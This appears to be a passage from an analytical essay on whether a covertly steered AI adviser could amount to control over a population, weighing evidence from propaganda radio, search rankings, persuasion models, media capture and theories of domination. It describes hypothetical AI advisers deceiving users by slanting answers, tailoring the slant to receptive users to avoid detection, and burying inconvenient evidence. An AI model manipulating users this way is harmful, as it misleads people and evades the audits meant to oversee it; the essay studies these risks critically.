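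Yanagizawa-Drott's results for militias seem to show two-step influence. He attributed 6,000 militia participants to reception in their own villages and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring ones. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. A steered adviser could similarly affect people who had never used it, through those who had, though he found no such spillover among civilians outside the militias.

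Later research casts doubt on the size of the effect. *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) used more accurate data on coverage and participation. It found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas that could receive RTLM, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019) rejects the idea of widespread direct effects, but accepts that the station set off some attacks and encouraged some of the most important perpetrators. Coverage maps also show only who could have listened. RTLM probably helped to start the killing in some places, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain.

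Besides persuading listeners, RTLM made clear that the government wanted them to kill Tutsis or take their property and would not punish them for it. The state's armed forces backed this message, so whatever the station's effect was, it does not show what a trusted voice can achieve without force.

### Failures and backfires

Much persuasion has no detectable effect. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, and the company cut its spending. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied openings and closures of American newspapers from 1868 to 1940 and found that an extra newspaper raised turnout, but partisan papers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote.

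Nazi propaganda sometimes backfired. Elections after March 1933 are a poor measure of what Germans thought, so Adena and colleagues used the number of Jews deported from each town before 1942, mostly after other Germans denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. The effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large in towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time but no such attacks, better reception was associated with fewer of both.

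Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that such a backlash should not happen, because everyone who receives persuasive information moves in the same direction and by about the same amount. The two findings may be compatible, though. A broadcast about a Jewish conspiracy also showed listeners what kind of government would make such a claim. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who didn't believe the claim may have thought worse of the regime. If so, they were responding sensibly to information that the regime had not meant to give them. Users of a covertly steered adviser would find it harder to react this way, since they wouldn't know that anyone was steering the answers.

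People also discount sources whose bias they know about. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that newspaper endorsements affected readers only when a paper departed from its usual side. Stock analysts are a closer parallel to AI advisers, because they give advice on questions that most of their readers can't judge. Some work for firms that also earn investment-banking fees from the companies they assess, and these analysts recommend buying more often. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found that large institutional investors ignored these analysts' recommendations to buy, while small investors followed them, just as they followed the advice of analysts without the conflict.

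In that case, the conflict of interest was no secret, and a rational investor should have given the advice almost no weight. Professional investors knew this and small ones apparently did not. Disclosing who pays for or controls an AI adviser might similarly protect the users who already know how to read such a disclosure and do little for the rest. (The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment did not reduce the choice of sponsored books by much either.)

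### Ruling through information

Elections and sales figures are fairly narrow tests. A government that controls most of what its citizens hear might be able to stay in power for decades, and Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that several have. Their *Informational Autocrats* (2019) describes a shift among dictators from mass terror to managing information.

In Guriev and Treisman's theory, the public wants a competent leader but cannot observe competence directly, so people judge by their living standards and what the media tell them. A smaller, better-informed elite knows how good the leader is. An incompetent leader can survive by buying the elite's silence or censoring it, and by flooding everyone else with good news, as Peru's government did by bribing television channels in the 1990s. Open violence would backfire, because the public would take it as a sign that the leader had failed.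 So these rulers hold elections, boast of their economic record and conceal any repression they use. Guriev and Treisman find that recent dictatorships have been less violent than earlier ones, and that their leaders are less popular among educated people, who have better access to information.

This is the strongest historical support for control without much force, and an AI adviser would be very useful to such a ruler. People might ask it whether the economy is growing, and few could check the answer. But they could check the price of bread, and the theory implies that the ruler needs more propaganda when living standards fall.

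The usual objection is that repression hasn't gone away. A government that jails one editor on a tax charge also frightens many others, so a short list of political prisoners may mean that intimidation works. The theory itself requires some repression, since someone has to silence the informed elite. Rulers can also return to open force when controlling information is no longer enough. Russia was one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples, but after invading Ukraine in 2022 it shut down most of its remaining independent media and imprisoned people for criticising the war. On this evidence, managing information reduces how much force a ruler needs, but no case shows that it has removed the need altogether.

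### Search rankings

Search engines answered people's own questions, and many people regarded them as neutral. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India researched two candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but for some people the engine listed the pages favouring one candidate first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Many participants did not notice the bias, and fewer noticed it when the engine placed one page favouring the other candidate near the top.

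The 20% is the increase in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate relative to the number who supported them before, not a shift of 20 percentage points. It applies only to undecided voters.

Critics also object to the experimental conditions. In the first experiments, Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew very little, and the search engine was their only source. The Indian experiment partly addresses this objection, because its participants were eligible to vote in a real national election taking place at the time. But the researchers asked them to search for political information and measured their preferences immediately afterwards. Epstein later claimed that biased results had given Hillary Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016. That estimate extends laboratory effects to the whole electorate, and the experiments don't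 establish that Google slanted its results on purpose. Google denies doing so.

Rankings can also have very little effect. In the e-book experiment, listing sponsored titles first had far less effect than having a chatbot argue for them, though readers may treat candidates differently from books.

### How an adviser differs from a broadcaster

The broadcasting studies have one clear advantage over most AI experiments, because they measured votes, party membership and violence among people living their ordinary lives. Most AI experiments measured opinions a few minutes after a conversation. Whether the broadcasting results apply to AI depends on what changes when each person has a separate conversation instead of hearing the same broadcast.

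Unlike Coughlin, who could not hear his listeners' objections, an AI adviser can answer them one by one. This probably makes it more persuasive, as the comparison of GPT-4o's conversations with its written messages suggests. But the user can also ask for the other side of the argument or for a source. A steered adviser has to slant its answers to all of these questions consistently, and a clumsy answer may reveal the slant.

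German radio broadcast the same message to tolerant and antisemitic towns, and it hurt the regime's cause in the tolerant ones. An AI adviser could avoid this by slanting its answers only for users who seemed receptive and answering everyone else normally. Experiments have found little benefit from tailoring arguments to people's personal details, but they haven't tested withholding an argument from people it would alienate, which might help more.

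Anyone in America with a radio could hear Coughlin, so newspapers could quote him and his opponents could reply. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a rule on controversial programmes that left him with almost no stations willing to sell him airtime. Each user of a steered AI adviser sees their own answers, so critics have no speech to quote and outsiders have to run audits to find a pattern.

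Private answers also have a disadvantage for the controller. People who hear a broadcast know that their neighbours have heard it too, which helps them act together. RTLM's listeners, for example, could assume that others also knew the killers would go unpunished. A chatbot's users can't assume that others have been told the same thing. An adviser may therefore be better at preventing collective action than at starting it. A resident who is angry about the incinerator may see no point in organising a protest if their adviser says that hardly anyone else minds.

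The comparison between broadcasting and AI assistants is weakest on who chooses the subject. Germans in the early 1930s decided whether to listen to the radio mainly based on its music, sport and entertainment, and the politics came with them. In 1932 the interior minister ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". An assistant can't easily impose politics on someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Velez and colleagues instructed an assistant to argue about basic income, but it seldom managed to do so.

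When users do raise the subject, the adviser may have an advantage over broadcasters. The persuasion rates for radio and television are averages that include people who were half listening or waiting for the next programme. Someone who asks about a candidate wants an answer and will probably read it, so the historical rates could underestimate the adviser's influence on those questions.

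## When influence over many people amounts to control

Father Coughlin probably cost Roosevelt many votes in 1936, but Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states. The scale premise is that steered advice would have a larger effect than this, large enough to amount to control. There is no agreed point at which influence becomes control, but someone who controlled a population would plausibly meet four conditions.

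1. The controller can choose the direction in which people move.
2. The effect is large enough to decide outcomes.
3. The steering works across many issues.
4. People cannot easily undo it.

All four come in degrees, and someone could reasonably drop one or add another.

### The four conditions

A chatbot that drives some of its users into delusions has a large effect on them, but nobody chose the delusions. A controller must be able to choose which way to move people. This seems possible in a single conversation, since Costello and colleagues found GPT-4o about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. But Nazi radio's antisemitic broadcasts seem to have worked in towns with a history of violence against Jews and backfired in some others. Someone who can only push people further in the direction they already lean has less control than the size of the effect suggests.

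How much influence amounts to control depends on how a society turns opinions into outcomes. An election gives the whole presidency to a candidate with 50.1% of the vote, so a tiny shift in votes can change who becomes president. But a one-point rise in the share of people saving for retirement means only that one more person in every hundred saves.

A company that can sway opinion on a single tax resembles a successful lobby group. To sway opinion on many subjects, it would normally have to slant its AI's answers on each one, and auditors could find any of those slants. Guingrich and colleagues describe a possible shortcut, which they call non-basic belief offloading. A person accepts an AI's view of which news sources are reliable, then forms many later beliefs by trusting those sources. The company would have to slant only the answer about sources. This is a theory of how beliefs connect,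 and nobody has shown that anyone could use it for control.

The fourth condition separates dependence from being trapped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still have effective rights to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If an adviser were steering its users, these safeguards would be the users' ability to ignore it, rival advisers they could switch to, and a legislature or court that could act. All of these require somebody to notice the steering, and some users will ask the adviser itself whether it is biased. However, the effects of most persuasion partly fade within months unless something renews them.

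### What one point would decide

Suppose half of the voters in a two-way race use the same steered assistant, and the steering raises support for one candidate by one percentage point among them. Support in the whole electorate rises by half a point. The other candidate loses the same half point, so the margin between them changes by a full point. In general,

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who use the assistant × shift in support among them

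If the steering only persuaded the other side's voters to stay at home, the margin would change by about half as much.

Some elections are close enough for this to matter. Hubenko's *Peru* (2026) reports that Keiko Fujimori won the country's presidential run-off in June with 50.135% of the vote, 49,641 votes ahead out of about 18.4 million. In October, Lula won Brazil's presidency by 51.78% to 48.22%, according to MercoPress' *Lula wins Brazil's presidency for a fourth time* (2026). The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* (2026), an unofficial list of American races that finished within two points, includes Louisiana's Senate race. The table shows how far the assistant's users would have had to shift to produce a tie. The last column uses the 15% of Americans who told pollsters they were likely to learn about candidates from a chatbot.

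| Contest | Winner's lead (points) | Shift needed if half of voters use the assistant | Shift needed if 15% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, presidency | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Louisiana, US Senate | 1.76 | 1.76 | 5.9 |
| Brazil, presidency | 3.56 | 3.56 | 11.9 |

A one-point shift among half of the voters would have changed who became president of Peru, and even an assistant with far fewer users could have changed the outcome. The same shift among half of the voters would not have changed the result in Louisiana or Brazil.

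Changing who controls a legislature is harder than changing the result of a single contest. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) describes a recount in a Minnesota district where the Democrat led by 324 votes, a lead that almost any influence could have reversed. But Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, so a controller who wanted to deny them a majority would have had to reverse at least 42 results.

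Velez and colleagues also estimated an effect of about one point for eight weeks of stealth persuasion on a yes-or-no question, although their data are compatible with no effect. They accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade. A controller would seldom know in advance which contests would finish within a point, because polls are often off by more than that, so it would have to try to influence many contests where it made no difference to the result.

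A controller who succeeded in Peru would still have been far from choosing what Peruvians believe. A one-point shift means that, on balance, one user in a hundred changed sides. The other 99 voted as they would have anyway, and the one was decisive because they were almost evenly split. The controller would also have had to choose between two candidates whom other people had put on the ballot. To raise a policy's support from 30% to 50%, an assistant used by half of the voters would have to raise support among its users by 40 points, nearly twice the shift that a single overt conversation about basic income achieved.

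Tipping an election can still put someone in charge of the police and the courts, so the arithmetic does not rule out the version of the argument about close elections. But that version is about gaining office, and the winner may then use plenty of force.

### Why a shared slant does not cancel

People have always taken slanted advice from friends, priests and newspapers, but much of the slant cancels out because different advisers lean in different directions. Suppose a hundred advisers have equal numbers of users, and each moves its users by one point in a direction unrelated to the others. The population as a whole will typically move by about a tenth of a point (1 ÷ √100). If everyone uses one adviser with the same one-point slant, the population moves by the full point.

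Real advisers are somewhere in between, because they learn from similar sources. If each has errors of typical size *s*, and any two have errors with correlation *r*, then averaging the answers of *n* advisers leaves a typical error of

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If advisers' errors are uncorrelated, the error in their average advice shrinks towards zero as the number of advisers grows. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging can remove at most about 55% of the error, and if it is 0.77, at most about 12%.

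*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any slant. A better sign of a shared slant is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

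After measuring the errors that the models share, Spiro looked for signs that these had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts did move toward the models', but no more than one would expect if both were getting closer to the truth. The spread of these errors to the public is therefore still conjecture, but the result is only weak evidence that they don't spread. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and the site's forecasters had little reason to defer to the models because they were much more accurate.

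### Years, children and feedback

A point a year sounds like ten points in a decade. Whether it would be depends on how much of each year's shift survives into the next:

eventual shift = yearly shift ÷ (1 − share that survives each year)

In the contest between AI and expert humans, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If a seventh survived each year, the total effect of a yearly one-point push would level off at about 1.2 points. If nine-tenths survived, it would approach ten. The experiment on basic income found no clear growth over eight weeks, which is weak evidence about what would happen over a decade. Coughlin's influence seems to have outlasted his broadcasts by years, so a low survival rate is not inevitable. But no one has measured a steered adviser's effect over even one year, so any forecast of large accumulation depends on a guess about the survival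 rate.

A population's views can also change without anyone changing their mind, as younger people replace older ones. If people vote for about 60 years, a third of the electorate is replaced in 20. An adviser that shifted only those new voters, by ten percentage points, would shift total support by a little over three. Children might be easier to influence than adults because they have fewer settled opinions and less experience to check an answer against. But parents, teachers and friends also influence them, and they tend to reject what authorities tell them. The main persuasion experiments recruited adults, so these arguments about children are conjecture.

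New issues present a similar opportunity. When a new technology or disease appears, nobody has an opinion about it yet, and an adviser may give many people their first account of it. The e-book experiment suggests that people without an existing opinion are easy to sway, but the political evidence is less clear. Velez and colleagues found that their stealth persuasion worked no better on people with weak opinions about basic income than on people with strong ones. The overt conversation may have worked slightly better on those with weak opinions, but this depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

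The most speculative form of accumulation is feedback, in which a slanted assistant influences what people write, developers collect that writing, and the next model learns the slant from it. There is evidence for the separate steps, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Jakesch and colleagues found an assistant's slant in its users' posts, and Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by training it on scripted news.

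The formula for yearly shifts applies here too. If a tenth of each model's slant carried over to the next through its training text, feedback would increase the original slant by only about 11% in total. The slant would grow without limit only if all of it, or more, carried over each time. That seems unlikely for now, because other text dilutes the slant and developers filter what they collect. It becomes more likely as AI writes more of the web.

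Beliefs can also spread between people. Guingrich and colleagues suggest that people who take their beliefs from AI could influence everyone else once their share of the population passes a tipping point somewhere below half. They cite experiments on social contagion in isolated villages and on how people regulate their emotions, but these are only loosely related to political advice.

### When everyone follows good advice

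If an assistant advised everyone with high blood pressure to get treatment, and they all did, far fewer of them would have strokes. One source would have changed the behaviour of millions of people. If that counts as control, it is hard to see why control would be wrong in itself.

A natural reply is that influence through trusted advice isn't control. People routinely defer to reliable experts, and their beliefs are usually more accurate for it. Nobody considers cardiologists to be controlling the population because many people trust their advice. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish delegating an inquiry ("research this; I'll decide") from offloading a belief, as when someone endorses a claim mainly because the AI did. By that standard, most patients offload their beliefs about blood pressure to a doctor, and they are healthier for it. So offloading can't be the whole objection to AI advice.

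This reply is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't consider what would make the advice change. Two assistants could give identical advice for years and still differ in this respect. If only new medical evidence would change the advice, the patients are following the evidence through an intermediary, and no one has chosen the direction. If a minister or an executive could change it for reasons of their own, and people would still follow it, then that person has the power to direct them.

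Deferring to doctors is safer than deferring to a single AI assistant, partly because there are so many doctors. They trained in different places, they can lose their licences, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. Someone who wanted all doctors to recommend a useless drug would have to win over or deceive the whole profession, whereas getting a single assistant to recommend it might take only one edit to its system prompt.

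Relying on one source can do harm even when nobody abuses it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. When many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, they can do worse as a group, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has, because they now make the same mistakes. In a more sceptical later review, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan warn against relying on a quick analogy with farms that plant a single crop. They doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere, and they think that concerns about agency count both for and against sharing one.

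A population is therefore not under anyone's control merely because everyone follows sound advice. The argument supports only a narrower worry about whoever can change the advice.

### A controller who never steers

Suppose a company could slant its assistant's answers about an election whenever it liked, but never did. The company would have no effect on what anyone believes, so it would not meet the second condition. Some philosophers think its users would still have grounds for complaint.

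Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Misrepresenting includes deceiving people and manipulating how they understand the option, so an adviser could interfere without any force. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out but lets the worker speak freely at election time, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit describes a more extreme case from the Romans, who thought a slave was unfree even if his kindly and gullible master let him do almost anything, because he still had a master.

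On this account, the company dominates its users if nothing outside the company restrains it, however good its intentions. The users need not know they are dominated, though Pettit thinks the company must know that it has the power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), philosophers in this tradition deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves. A company's published promise not to steer its users would therefore not be enough, but independent audits, enforceable law and an easy way to leave might be. Pettit does not require perfect protection, and allows that social norms or the prospect of disgrace can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough. The embarrassment that led xAI to reverse the change to Grok was a check of this kind, though it worked only after the change had been made.

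The usual objection to treating the capacity to interfere as domination is that it makes domination far too common. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone with a gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings, so on this view every persuasive person dominates their gullible neighbours. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference, so the company that could steer people but never does would dominate nobody.

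One answer is to ask what would happen to someone who used the power. A charming neighbour who took people's savings might go to prison. A company that left one air-quality study out of its answers about an incinerator might face no penalty at all. The objection is therefore weaker against the company, though better audits and laws would strengthen it.

Domination is narrower than control in one respect. A ministry that openly recommends a vaccine and gives its honest reasons does not interfere, however many people it persuades, because it misrepresents nothing. Pettit also cares most about the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as whom to associate with or where to live, so the power to steer people to a worse restaurant would hardly count as domination.

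But domination is also easier to establish, because it requires only the power to misrepresent people's options, however many minds this would change. A controller who has this power but never uses it does not govern what a population believes. The argument still supports the narrower claim that users' access to honest answers depends on the controller's goodwill, even if steering turns out to move opinion by only a point.

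### Similar views with nobody steering

In the last case, everyone who uses AI advisers gradually comes to hold similar views on diet, child-rearing and taxes, without anyone intending it. Sam Altman worries about this kind of drift.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's output more alike. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but less varied as a group. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites another in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions without coordination. In that paper's own simulated freight market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on the models. Short stories and freight contracts differ greatly from moral and political convictions, so the idea that whole populations will converge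 is still conjecture.

Even if they did, it would not be control, because nobody would have chosen the direction. Nor would it be domination in Pettit's sense, which requires a dominator, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over that requirement. Some philosophers argue that social structures can dominate people by themselves. A recent example is warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm can cut and who cannot contest it. Institutions differ from weather, which limits people without dominating them, because people could have made institutions differently.

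Pettit's narrower usage seems more helpful for judging this argument, because otherwise almost any widespread habit could count as domination. Drift may still be harmful, though. Tocqueville described something close to it in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He feared democracies would produce a mild despotism, in which a protective government looked after people's pleasures and managed their affairs until they lost the habit of running their own lives. Under such a power, "the will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided". He thought people would put up with it because they had elected their guardians.

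Tocqueville's despotism has a government in charge, so it is not quite drift. It also involves some force, because it works through a network of small, complicated rules. But Tocqueville thought dependence in small matters was more dangerous than in major ones, because it happens every day, provokes no resistance, and leaves people unable to choose good rulers on the rare occasions when they vote.

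If Tocqueville was right, everyday requests about what to cook or how to answer a partner's message matter more than requests for a voting recommendation, which occur in one in ten thousand conversations. The fourth condition could then be met without a controller, because people who had stopped judging for themselves would find it hard to judge whether to give up the adviser. Tocqueville was making a prediction that experiments lasting eight weeks or less cannot test, so this version of the argument remains a warning that people could lose their independence without anyone controlling them.

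His remedies included local self-government, voluntary associations and independent courts. He trusted the press most, because it lets one isolated person appeal to everyone else, and he thought servitude could not be complete while the press was free.

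## Whether competing sources prevent control

A controller who slants an adviser has to contend with everyone who has a reason to contradict it. If an assistant tells residents that an incinerator is harmless, the plant's opponents can publish the air-quality study, a newspaper can report it, and a rival assistant can give a better answer. None of them needs the adviser's reach or skill, because one document may be enough to expose a false claim. They also have an incentive to expose it, since the newspaper would get a story and the rival company might get customers. Corrections can reverse a false belief within minutes, at least when they answer the exact claims a person has just heard. If campaigns on both sides use AI, their effects may cancel out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) raises this possibility in its review of research on AI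 persuasion.

Anyone who thinks competing sources would not prevent control therefore has to explain why so many people with so much to gain would fail to prevent it. Economists have studied when rival sources bring out the truth, starting with a case with only one source.

### A prosecutor who never lies

The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

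Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does better with a less precise one, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants,

- 30 are guilty, and the evidence points to guilt for all of them;
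- 70 are innocent, and the evidence points to guilt for 30 of them and clears the other 40.

When the evidence points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30 ÷ 60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons perfectly about the results. But the investigation benefits only the prosecutor. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

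Having to report evidence honestly limits what the prosecutor can achieve. At least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, so if only 10% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get no more than 20% of them all convicted. Similarly, a controller who had to report honestly to a fully rational public could not make that public believe just anything. Users of a steered adviser have less protection than the judge because they don't know what the adviser looked for or that anyone had an interest in the result.

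### Adding a defence lawyer

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible and can also order investigations. If the defence were the only source, it would investigate nothing and the judge would acquit everyone. When both lawyers can investigate, the judge learns whether each defendant is guilty and convicts only the 30 who are.

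This happens because each lawyer can add evidence but cannot remove what the other has produced. Suppose the prosecutor orders his usual investigation, which leaves 60 defendants who each have a 50% chance of being guilty. The defence can order a further test that identifies just one of the guilty. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, which is slightly under 50%, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one innocent person, which brings the rest back up to 50%. As long as anyone's guilt is in doubt, one of the lawyers gains from another test. (In the model they choose their investigations at the same time, but the same reasoning rules out every outcome except full disclosure.)

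Neither lawyer cares about the truth, so this is an impressive result for competition. It depends on several conditions, however.

- The sources have directly opposed interests. Their payoffs must also not rise in a straight line with the judge's belief, because then neither would gain on average from another test.
- Investigating is free, and each source can investigate anything, including whatever the other has examined.
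- No source starts with private information.
- The judge sees what each side chose to investigate, hears all the results and understands them without effort.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that sources with directly opposed interests still disclose everything in most cases, even when their evidence is independent and they cannot build on each other's tests. But *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that, in general, competition can increase or reduce how much people learn.

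The assumption about the judge is the least realistic one for AI advisers. As Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, it means that no source can drown out another with many useless messages. Real people have limited time and attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims from an AI could leave people unable to work out what matters most. An adviser that mentions the air-quality study among 30 points in the incinerator's favour could have much the same effect on a busy resident as one that hides it.

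### Rivals with something in common

Few rivals outside a courtroom have directly opposed interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of two firms that can each advertise evidence about either firm's product. Both products might be good, both might be bad, or only the second firm's might be good. Competition reveals whether the products differ, because one firm gains when customers learn that they do and the other gains when customers learn that they don't. But if the products are equal in quality, both firms want customers to think they are good, so customers may never learn whether they are.

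An AI company would probably be glad to show that a rival's assistant favours its own maker. But if every assistant played down the case for regulating AI, no company would have much reason to point it out.

In a similar version of the courtroom example, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the open question is whether the CIA obtained the confession by torture. Both lawyers know that terrorist organisations would learn from the answer, and neither wants to help them. The more the lawyers care about this, the less the judge may learn, and if they care enough, neither reveals anything.

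A source with different interests can solve the problem. If the whole AI industry shared a slant, a newspaper or campaign group might be willing to report it, provided the newspaper or group was independent of the industry and of anyone else who wanted the slant.

### Buying silence

Media capture is the control of nominally independent media by a government or other interest, through payment, pressure or ownership. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the economist Andrea Prat uses a model from earlier work with Timothy Besley to explain why capture gets harder as the number of owners grows.

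A politician facing re-election has done something that would lose her the vote, and every news outlet can publish it. She can pay them to keep quiet, but a scoop brings an outlet readers and prestige, so she has to offer at least what the story is worth. Each outlet can demand the full value of an exclusive, because it would have one if all the others stayed silent. If an exclusive is worth £1 million, silencing ten outlets costs £10 million. A government can also offer policies that suit an outlet's owner instead of cash.

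Leaders seem to stay in office longer where the media are concentrated. According to the essay, they last about five years on average in countries where the top five newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and more than ten years where the top five have a larger share. This fits the theory, but leaders who stay in office longer also have more opportunity to put newspapers under their allies' control.

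Peru provides unusually direct evidence of capture. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the security chief of President Alberto Fujimori, paid most of the country's television networks and many of its newspapers for favourable coverage, and he kept detailed records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he paid the owners of television channels about 100 times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He evidently thought television was the greatest threat to the government. After Channel 2 reported on abuses by the security services, the government also took away its owner's Peruvian citizenship, which he needed to own a television station.

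Montesinos did not pay Channel N, a cable news channel with a very small audience. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman in cash to change sides. Other channels then showed the video. Within days Fujimori announced a new election in which he would not stand, and in November he fled to Japan and resigned.

The case partly supports both sides. A single small outlet helped bring down a government that had bought almost all the others, so a controller who leaves one source free is taking a risk. But independent newspapers had criticised Fujimori for years without bringing him down. Channel N had a video that nobody could explain away, and broadcast it just after an election that many Peruvians considered unfair. Slanted answers about an incinerator are unlikely to produce such clear evidence, although a leaked system prompt might provide it.

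AI companies may also be cheaper to capture than newspapers. Only a few of them run the most widely used assistants, so a government would have few deals to make. Assistants also answer in private, whereas a newspaper that breaks a story gets public credit. If only one assistant answered honestly about a scandal, most of its users would never know that the others had not, so the company might gain few customers from its honesty. In the model, the government could then pay the company less to stay silent.

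### Access without use

People can also ignore independent sources. Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship. Nearly half of these students never used it. Almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites, and access alone did little to change what students knew or believed.

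Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, partly by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the Chinese media had censored, and became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Before they tried the news, they had probably underestimated how useful it would be.

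The students passed on only a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang calculated that, because demand for uncensored information was so low and people shared so little of it, Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens had free access to the open internet.

These were students at top universities in a country where taking an interest in politics can be risky, so the result may not apply directly to people choosing between assistants in London or Chicago. People there don't need a special tool to get a second opinion, but they find it just as hard to know when to look for one. A resident who gets a clear and plausible answer about the incinerator has little reason to suspect that it leaves out a study they have never heard of.

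If people have to check an adviser's answers themselves, competition protects mainly those who do. For example, if a fifth of users compare the answers with another source, and this removes the slant's whole effect on them, four-fifths of the total effect remains. To protect the other users, someone has to publicise the slant, as Channel N publicised the bribes. Auditors could do this for AI advisers, if people heard about the results and believed them.

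### How many sources people use

An adviser is more dangerous if its users consult nobody else than if the same number of users also read three newspapers. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently from how they would have with unbiased reporting, and calculates an upper limit for it.

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, explain the calculation with an imaginary country that has six news outlets, each of which reaches a third of the voters. By audience, all six look equally important. But one television channel is the only source its viewers have, while readers of one of the newspapers also use two websites. An outlet's attention share takes account of this. It counts 1 for a voter who uses only that outlet, ½ for a voter who uses one other, ⅓ for a voter who uses two others, and so on, and then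 averages over all voters. The television channel's attention share is ⅓, and the newspaper's is ⅓ of ⅓, or 1/9. The measure of power follows from this:

power = attention share ÷ (1 − attention share)

This is the largest lead that the outlet could wipe out by supporting the other candidate, if voters took everything they heard at face value. For the television channel it is ½, or 50 percentage points, which could turn a 75–25 defeat into a draw. For the newspaper it is only 12.5 points. If only some voters are this trusting, the formula uses the attention share multiplied by the proportion of trusting voters.

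Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. On average, the most powerful organisation in a country had an attention share of about 12%. The BBC had the highest, at 34%, which by the formula would let it overcome a lead of about 52 points. Few people would believe that it could. The formula gives an upper limit, which can be far above any likely effect. If one voter in ten took the news at face value, the BBC could overcome a lead of at most 3.5 points.

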